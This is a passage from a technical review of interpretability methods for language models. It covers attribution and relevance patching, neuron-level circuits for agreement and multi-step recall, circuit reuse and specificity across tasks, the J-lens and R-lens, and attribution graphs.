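If researchers patch only the highest-ranked components, underestimating a component is worse than overestimating it, because they will never test the one they missed. Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important components. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) traces another such failure to the softmax in attention. If two earlier tokens carry the same information, less attention to one means more attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. The gradient can then vanish for attention scores that matter a great deal.

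Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the size of these errors. If a is the original activation and δ the change, the true effect is

$$L(a+\delta)-L(a)=\nabla L\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta+\dots$$

where H contains the second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. For L = a², changing a from 1 to 3 raises the output by 8. The first term gives 4 and the second supplies the missing 4.

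Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. Corrections based only on the activation function made the estimates worse. Calculating the second term for the whole network takes one additional backward pass, and repeating the calculation in several small steps improves the estimates further. For the five most important components in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the average error on the indirect-object task from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On a factual recall task, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%.

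In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so testing only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang did not include relevance patching in their comparison, so it is unclear which approach is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

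Patching scores are mainly a means of finding a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. To test a candidate circuit C, researchers set all the other components to their average activations and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They also do the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. This gives two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

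Here m is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers, M is the full model, ∅ is the model with every candidate component replaced by its average, and C̄ is everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 0.4 for the model without the circuit, and 0 for the fully averaged model, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

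Jafari and colleagues applied these measures to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Results like this supported a common belief that neurons are the wrong units for understanding a language model and that researchers must first learn new units.

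Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the outputs of MLP blocks as neurons, rather than the hidden activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP block expands the 4,096 numbers at each token position to 14,336 hidden activations, which a final matrix, the down-projection, mixes into 4,096 outputs. A nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately before the down-projection, so there is a reason for features to occupy separate units. There is no similar reason for a single output to correspond to a feature, because each output is a sum over all the hidden units.

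Arora and colleagues tested this on four kinds of sentence. In one, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons for each kind using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. When they ranked with Integrated Gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

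With relevance patching, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The method needed one backward pass, compared with ten for Integrated Gradients. The test removed only MLP neurons and left the attention blocks intact, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

The method also works without a second prompt, which is useful because people who audit a model often do not have a matching prompt that differs in just one respect. The activation itself then replaces the change in activation, so the score is the neuron's ordinary LRP relevance. Circuits chosen this way were again smaller than those from Integrated Gradients.

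The choice of ranking method matters less for larger components. On a public benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, relevance patching and a version of attribution patching that scores connections both had an average error of 0.08 over five tasks in Llama 3.1. A random choice had an error of 0.74.

### Whether the neurons are readable

In the dense blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, a few hundred hidden units are enough for agreement, rather than thousands. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Information in these blocks therefore appeared spread out partly because it was measured after the down-projection. The result may not hold for the dense layers of older image classifiers, which have a different structure and solve different tasks.

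The evidence is mixed on whether a person can understand what each unit does. In the agreement circuit, one neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes its role easy to guess. Another responds to English plural subjects, but its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem". A third activates positively at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural forms in other languages. Someone reading only the automatic descriptions would learn little about grammar from this circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

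They had more success with the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Relevance picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study had found the same categories in another model, using learned features instead of neurons.

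The researchers tested the groups' supposed roles by steering, which means multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number. If the "Texas" neurons represent the intermediate step, suppressing them should make the model name the capital of another state, and it did. Steering changed the model's first choice for every group except "state", and the changes fitted those roles. These results support an account of the steps in the calculation, which no list of relevance values could do alone.

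The researchers also steered one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. On more than half of them, this changed the model's first choice from the capital to the state. This result is better evidence than the results for the six groups, because the neuron had a similar effect on many questions. For the groups, the researchers selected the neurons by hand and set the steering strength separately for each group. Steering other neurons with equally high relevance but unrelated descriptions would be a useful comparison.

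### Neurons for a particular language

High relevance can suggest what a group of neurons is for, but an intervention may not confirm it. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons that LLaMA2-7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. They used AttnLRP to calculate the relevance of each MLP neuron on many texts in each language, and then the kurtosis of these values:

$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

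where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on a tenth of the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 8. If its relevance is 1 on half of the texts, the kurtosis is 1. Le and Li selected neurons with a high kurtosis in one language and a low kurtosis in the others.

This is an odd criterion for language. A neuron that contributed about equally to every Vietnamese text and to nothing else would have a low kurtosis for Vietnamese, while a neuron for a rare topic could have a high one. The case for the selected neurons therefore rests on the intervention. Le and Li set their activations to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, with a different benchmark for each language. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

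| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| "English" neurons | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| "Vietnamese" neurons | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| "Chinese" neurons | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number as "English" | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Random, same number as "Vietnamese" | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Random, same number as "Chinese" | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

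Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing (25% with four options), so they clearly matter for Vietnamese. But removing them also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, almost as much as removing the English neurons did. The English neurons were not specific to English either. Without them, the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing in English, but about 70% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese.

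The method failed for Chinese on this test. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons lowered the Chinese score more than removing the Chinese neurons did. Le and Li's claim of a consistent advantage over random selection is therefore wrong for Chinese, although the same neurons did better in their test of free-form answers.

The most convincing result comes from the chat version of the model, where removing the same Vietnamese neurons, without selecting them again, lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. Removing neurons selected by how often they were active, as in an older method, had almost no effect on any language in either version. Relevance thus finds neurons that matter, but calling them "language-specific" is often an overstatement.

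Setting activations to zero is also crude, because a neuron's activation may never be zero in normal operation. Some of the general damage may come from these unusual values. Replacing activations with their averages, as Arora and colleagues did, is likely to disturb the model less.

### A grammar circuit during training

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used relevance patching to follow the agreement mechanism through the training of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m. They called the method a "hypothesis generator" and accepted a set of neurons only after testing it by intervention.

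Their measure is the agreement gap G, the difference in log probability between two verb forms. For "The key to the cabinet", a positive gap means that the model prefers "is" to "are". They define

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{avg}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G'}$$

where G_avg is the gap after setting the circuit to its average activations, G_swap the gap after giving it the activations from "The keys to the cabinet", and G′ the model's normal gap for that second sentence. Sufficiency is 100% if changing only the circuit has the same effect as changing the subject.

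Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got 99.0% of the pairs right, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. The mechanism changed much more than the behaviour. Reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 neurons at the subject's position at step 2,000, but only about 31 at the end. Two attention heads in layer 15 initially carried most of the information about number to the verb's position, but a head in layer 13 later took over most of this role. A description of the early circuit would therefore be wrong about the finished model, although the two models give nearly the same answers.

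Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for the finished model. The model's average gap on 192 test sentences was normally 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%, and replacing them with swapped ones changed it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. Using every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, would have raised necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%.

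Five of the 18 neurons work against agreement. Averaging all five raised the gap by about a quarter. LRP rules that discard negative relevance would be a poor choice for finding neurons like these.

The researchers chose the circuit partly by hand, adding some candidates from another method to those from relevance patching and then removing three neurons that made little difference. Still, all 18 neurons in the circuit were among the 35 with the highest relevance. The top of the ranking was also fairly stable. When the researchers changed how relevance passes through other MLP blocks, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. So the method seems reliable for finding the most important neurons, but much less so for deciding which neurons belong to a larger circuit.

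The researchers had found the circuit with sentences from one template, so they also tried it on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. They changed each subject from singular to plural or the reverse and measured a sufficiency of 82%. Sufficiency was also above 80% for new nouns and new verbs. But when they inserted an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", it dropped to 42%. The neurons that select the verb form may work only directly after a noun.

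### Redundant components and narrow tasks

Even true activation patching can miss important components, because it usually changes only one component at a time. In the earlier example, where the output is twice the OR of two units, each unit gets a score of zero, although switching off both would lower the output from 2 to 0. The completeness test can reveal that a circuit is missing such a backup, because the behaviour persists after the circuit is removed. To find the backup directly, researchers would have to test combinations, and the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs at a single token position.

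The second prompt also determines what an experiment can find. When researchers exchange "John" and "Mary", a component that recognises that a name should come next has the same activation in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even though the model may be unable to do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such results are subtle to interpret. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* on how to run these experiments, including how to alter the prompt and measure the output.

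Most of the successful circuits concern a choice between two possible next words in sentences generated from templates. Jafari and colleagues note that free-form text and cases without a known second prompt remain to be explored. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons without a second prompt, but their main test still used template sentences and pairs of verb forms.

These tasks are convenient because the correct rule is already known. But this also means that anyone who knows English grammar can predict most of the model's answers, so a circuit for agreement adds little to those predictions. The circuit could add more where the model breaks the rule. At the end of training, Pythia-1b made its errors when the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject. A harder test would be to predict from the 18 neurons which of these sentences the model gets wrong.

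## Whether relevance results hold across inputs and tasks

The agreement circuit worked for new nouns and verbs, but much less well after an inserted adverb. Researchers usually build circuits by pooling scores from many examples. This doesn't show whether individual examples rely on the same parts of the network, or whether the network uses those parts specifically for the task. Li and Subramani measured both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using relevance patching as one of two methods.

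### Reuse, necessity and specificity

The researchers used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, identifying the indirect object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering easy and hard science questions from school exams. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters. For each task, they scored the model's parts on 1,000 examples and kept 200 others for testing.

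They worked at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, the parts are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the fine level, they are individual MLP neurons, of which each model has between 229,376 and 350,208. The 10% of parts with the highest scores on example i form that example's circuit C_i. The task circuit S contains every part that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

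$$\text{reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}. The task circuit is {a, b}, the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. The shares are 1, 1 and 0.5, so reuse, their average, is 83%. If the scores were random, each part would appear in about 10% of the example circuits. Almost no part would appear in half of them, so reuse would be close to zero.

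To measure necessity, Li and Subramani set the activations of the task circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and composition:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{random removed}}-\text{Acc}_{S\text{ removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full model}}}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time when intact, 80% after the random removal and 35% after the circuit is removed, necessity is 0.5. Yao and colleagues used the same word for a measure without a random comparison. The specificity gap is how many percentage points more a task's performance falls when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed, averaged over the other five tasks.

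### Coarse circuits and neuron circuits

The second method, EAP-IG, is a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The table gives the median reuse and the mean of the other two measures:

| Method and parts | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching, heads and blocks | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Relevance patching, neurons | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |
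| EAP-IG, heads and blocks | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |

At the coarse level, relevance patching selected mostly the same heads and blocks for every example of a task. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. The gap averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the Llama and Qwen models it was between −1.0 and 1.1, so a coarse circuit was no more important for its own task than for the others.

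The coarse necessity values are hard to interpret because the models have so few MLP blocks. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the circuit from relevance patching contains about 11 of the 26 blocks, so the random set must consist of 11 of the remaining 15. Removing that many blocks probably makes the model fail whichever ones they are, which would explain the low value of 0.11. EAP-IG's necessity of 0.56 for addition in Llama 3.2 3B may well be too high, because its circuit contains all 28 blocks and leaves none for a matching random set. The specificity gap doesn't depend on the random set.

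The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but only 4.5% of an example's circuit belonged to the task circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the task circuits ranged from about 490 neurons for the hard science questions to about 6,600 for the colour questions. Removing these small groups did far more damage than removing random neurons. Relevance can therefore be used to identify some neurons that matter throughout a task, but many more of the neurons identified vary from one example to the next.

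The low reuse may be partly due to the cut-off. In Llama 3.2 3B, 10% of the neurons is about 23,000 per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for agreement in a larger model. Many of the 23,000 probably have negligible effects, so there is no reason to expect them to recur. Li and Subramani found low reuse at smaller cut-offs too, but even their smallest, 1%, includes about 2,300 neurons. The very top of the ranking could be more stable, as it was when Yao and colleagues changed one of the propagation rules.

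Some of the variation is real, however, as the indirect-object task shows. Removing the neurons shared by its examples left the models' accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this result in Gemma 2 2B, using EAP-IG and sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 shared features had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A summary that includes only the shared features would therefore describe the template and omit the features that determine the answer.

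Autoencoder features did not solve the general problem either. Their average reuse in this model was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and blocks. They were about as specific as neurons, although their circuits were ten times smaller.

Li and Subramani suggest several reasons why the coarse circuits overlap. MLP blocks may do general work that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge. A block can also represent many features, so two tasks may use the same block for different purposes. The model may also apply the same operations to many tasks, in which case the overlap is a finding rather than a fault of the method. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, and the other two attended to task-relevant words whatever the task. This supports the idea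 that some parts are general-purpose, but Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 blocks do.

### When two methods find different circuits

The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two sets by dividing the number of members they share by the number in either set. Two circuits of ten parts with four in common score 4/16, or 0.25. For the same model and task, circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG had an average index of 0.23 at the coarse level and 0.16 for neurons. Pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56 at the coarse level. Changing the method altered the coarse circuit more than changing the task did.

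Yet both methods' neuron circuits had a necessity of about 0.5. Two different circuits can both have this necessity even if the network has only one mechanism. If a calculation passes through neuron A and then neuron B, removing either one stops it, so one method could report A and the other B. The disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is wrong, but neither list is the complete mechanism.

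Redundant parts can also lead to different circuits. If the output is the OR of two active units, a procedure that removes one part at a time can remove whichever unit it tests first, but must then keep the other. Both resulting circuits reproduce the output, although they have no part in common.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in the computation. In their main task, a model should copy a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. They used ACDC rather than LRP. ACDC tries removing each connection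 between components and keeps it only if its removal changes the output by more than a set amount.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so someone comparing only the circuits might conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

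To check this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points, or 97% as much, on the others. This ratio ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models, so the supposedly specialised connections helped with all words.

The connections shared by all five conditions retained only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. This would happen if the model had several routes for the same step and ACDC sometimes kept one and sometimes another. Requiring a part to recur in every example can therefore hide a mechanism that all the examples share. The low neuron reuse that Li and Subramani found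 may also hide a shared mechanism, although they required neurons to recur in only half of the examples.

To check that their test does not always find a single mechanism, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing the attention heads of the upper layers impaired only the copying, and removing the MLP blocks of those layers impaired only the memorised answers. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated extractions of the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as clearly separated as these.

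Circuits from different frequency bands were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, where circuit size did not vary consistently with frequency, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Connections specific to one band again helped almost as much on the others, with ratios between 94% and 99%.

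Another of their experiments swapped the residual stream between prompts with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts used words from the same band. However, these rates are from the layer where the swap worked best, which was usually close to the output. By that point the model has largely computed the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about how it does so.

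Circuits found by different methods can differ greatly in accuracy. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits were 2% to 15% accurate, while ACDC circuits of the same size were 88% to 96% accurate. Overlap alone cannot show whether relevance patching and EAP-IG found parts of the same mechanism in Li and Subramani's six tasks. Testing this would require running each circuit on its own, adding the parts that only the other method found, and measuring what changes.

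How a circuit is tested also affects the result. When Makou and colleagues kept all outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the connections ACDC had selected, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Tests that keep whole heads or neurons similarly favour the circuit, because they also keep connections that nobody has identified as part of it.

### Agreement produced by the comparison

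Circuits can also appear more alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary network with those from a sparse network, in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. They did not use LRP either.

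The ten top-ranked attention heads of the two networks overlapped mainly because of how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software ranked these by their number, which gave the same order in both networks. The resulting average Jaccard index of 0.666 suggests a common mechanism, but it fell to 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. For groups of connections, the index was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random selection weighted by the scores.

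Even a high index may mean little without such a baseline. Two extractions from the same network had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse network. The index of 0.16 between the neuron circuits of relevance patching and EAP-IG is low but well above chance, since two random sets that each contained 3% of a model's neurons would have an index of about 0.015.

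The Lean experiments also found parts of a circuit that were clearly specific to combining rules. To prove "(p and q) or r" from p and q, the network has to apply the rule for "and" inside the rule for "or". Sheng and Fu removed the parts of the combined task's circuit that were not in the circuits for the single rules. In the sparse network, accuracy on five such combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. Comparing circuits between tasks can therefore help locate parts that matter for combining rules, which a circuit for one task would not reveal. However, this is one unusually sparse network, and the removed parts mattered much more for some combinations than for others.

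### Averaging effects over many contexts

Another way to infer general behaviour from examples is to average the effect of a hidden activation over many unrelated texts. Averaging pixel maps worked badly because the same pixel shows different things in different pictures. A direction in a model's residual stream is better suited to averaging because the later layers process it with the same weights in every text.

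The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens) uses this idea. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Let x_s be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position s, and z_u the final layer's residual stream at the same or a later position u. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the numbers in z_u change with the numbers in x_s. The J-lens averages this matrix over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts:

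$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\;s\le u}\;\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial x_s}$$

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's last steps gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such an activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The older logit lens leaves out J_ℓ and treats the intermediate activation as if it had reached the final layer.

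Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a nearly exact linear map for one input. That map describes the calculation for its own input more precisely than the J-lens does, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for other inputs. The J-lens uses one averaged map for all inputs, so it can miss effects that depend on context. For example, if an activation raises the score of "Mars" by 2 in half of the texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero.

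In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. During the copying, the lens showed "nine" in intermediate layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The directions came from averages over other texts, so this result is good evidence that they have a fairly stable effect on what the model reports.

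The lens has clear limits as a general account. It can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. It also produces an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words were mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether the lens misses content in those layers that could be put into words, or whether there is none.

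### LRP rules in the backward pass

The R-lens, also from 2026, suggests that the gradient-based lens is at least partly the cause. The R-lens keeps the same averaging but replaces the gradients with LRP coefficients, using the same rules for normalisation layers and MLP blocks as relevance patching. In the tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, it also holds constant the weights that choose the blocks.

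Its developers compared the two lenses on prompts with a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars" for "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". Other prompts contained a foreign-language question, a misspelt word, the first line of a rhyming couplet, or a passage that hinted at an unnamed idea. The developers checked whether the concept was among each lens's top ten words at each layer.

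The R-lens found the concept more often in all models except the smallest ordinary one and the smallest mixture of experts. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). This is encouraging for LRP, since relevance patching had been much less accurate in the largest model Jafari and colleagues tested. But the two studies measured different things, and naming the right concept is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

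The R-lens often showed concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The layer 2 result may reflect an association between "sushi" and "Japan" that appears in any sentence, rather than a step in answering the question. Applying the R-lens to "sushi" in a recipe would help to distinguish the two.

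An intervention provides better evidence that the model uses the concepts the lens identifies. On 30 two-step questions, the developers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the activations at the second-to-last token, and compared eight answers per question before and after. In every model, removing the R-lens direction from all layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The same was true when they removed the directions only from the first half of the layers, except in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models.

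The comparison used only directions for the correct concept. A direction that carries more of the total activation would do more damage when removed, even if much of that activation had nothing to do with the concept. Removing the R-lens direction for "Venus" from the question about Mars would show how much of the loss was due to removing "Mars" in particular.

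## What a general account needs beyond relevance

The J-lens and the R-lens average an activation's effect over many texts, so their results still depend on which texts the researchers choose. A network's weights are the same for every text, so several groups have tried to use them to explain networks. Some of these attempts build on LRP.

Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(2a − 3b), where a and b are the activations of two units in the layer below. Each lower unit contributes its activation times its weight. On one input, a is 4 and b is 1, so the contributions are 8 and −3 and the hidden unit's activation is 5. On another input, a is 1 and b is 0, so the contributions are 2 and 0. The contributions change with the input, but the weights stay at 2 and −3.

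The basic rule assigns relevance in proportion to the contributions, so someone who had only the second input's relevance values would conclude that b doesn't matter. With the weights, they could calculate the unit's activation for any a and b, including pairs that never occurred in the data. For example, they could work out that the unit is inactive when both are 1.

In a large network, however, most units influence each other through other units, whose response depends on the input. There are also far too many weights to read. *Visualizing Weights* generally examines the largest ones and does not establish how much of the mechanism lies in the long tail of small weights it leaves unread.

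### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how hidden features contribute to one another and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build such graphs with a transcoder, an extra network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks from their inputs. The transcoder's units, called features, far outnumber those in the MLP blocks, and only a few are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder replaces the blocks' computation.

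Each feature reads from the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes along another. The strength of the direct connection between two features is therefore a fixed number, called a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the first feature's writing direction and the second's reading direction. If these directions are (1, 2) and (3, −1), the virtual weight is 1.

The graph for one prompt takes four steps:

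1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features.
2. Hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers constant at their values for this prompt, as Ali and colleagues did for LRP. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's.
3. Calculate the contribution of every active feature s to every later one t, which is A = a_s w_st. The weight w_st adds up all the direct routes between them, including those through the frozen attention.
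4. Remove features and connections with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this typically removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each connect to a feature for their first letter, and those features connect to one that promotes "DAG". A relevance map could highlight the same three words but would not show these intermediate steps.

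Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by training a transcoder with 30 million features. This training takes a lot of computation, whereas LRP needs no training. The transcoder also only approximates the original model. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the transcoder without error terms reproduced the model's most likely next token for half of the prompts. Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but this is not evidence that the steps in the graph are right, because the error terms simply make up the difference.

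Interventions provide better evidence. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also made the same changes in the graph's simplified model and in the real one. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict the effects of interventions only in part, and mainly over short distances.

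### Why a graph holds for one prompt

Even the weights in such a graph are partly local, because they include the attention weights for that prompt. The graph also can't explain why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

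Attributions also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, although their inactivity can be important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher may need to know why the features that promote declining were inactive.

Several graphs are also hard to combine into a general account. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had divided "say during" into several narrower features. Researchers can group such features by hand, but this takes time and probably loses information.

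Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping and labelling. Their graphs use MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, and they select the neurons by relevance patching, so LRP rules supply the contributions. Each neuron gets a profile for every prompt, made up of the contributions of the input tokens to the neuron and of the neuron to the likely outputs. Two neurons are similar if both parts of their profiles are similar:

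$$S=\frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}}$$

Here s_in and s_out are cosines, with negative values set to zero. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the similarity S is 0.45. If two neurons push the outputs in opposite directions, S is zero, however similar their inputs are. The method averages S over prompts and clusters the neurons.

A language model then writes several descriptions of each cluster, and another predicts the contributions from each description. The best description is the one whose predictions correlate most strongly with the true values. For eight clusters from the questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on average for input contributions, compared with 0.78 for labels written by people. For output contributions, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human labels 0.65.

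ADAG therefore makes graphs for many prompts much easier to read. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and some further ones used Qwen3 32B, so it has been tested on larger models than most of the LRP work on hidden units. But a high score means that a description predicts relevance values, which is easier than predicting what the model will say, especially since both language models work with the same prompts. Arora and colleagues also found clusters whose activations they could change to steer the model's answers, which is more direct evidence about the network.

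### Reading weights across prompts

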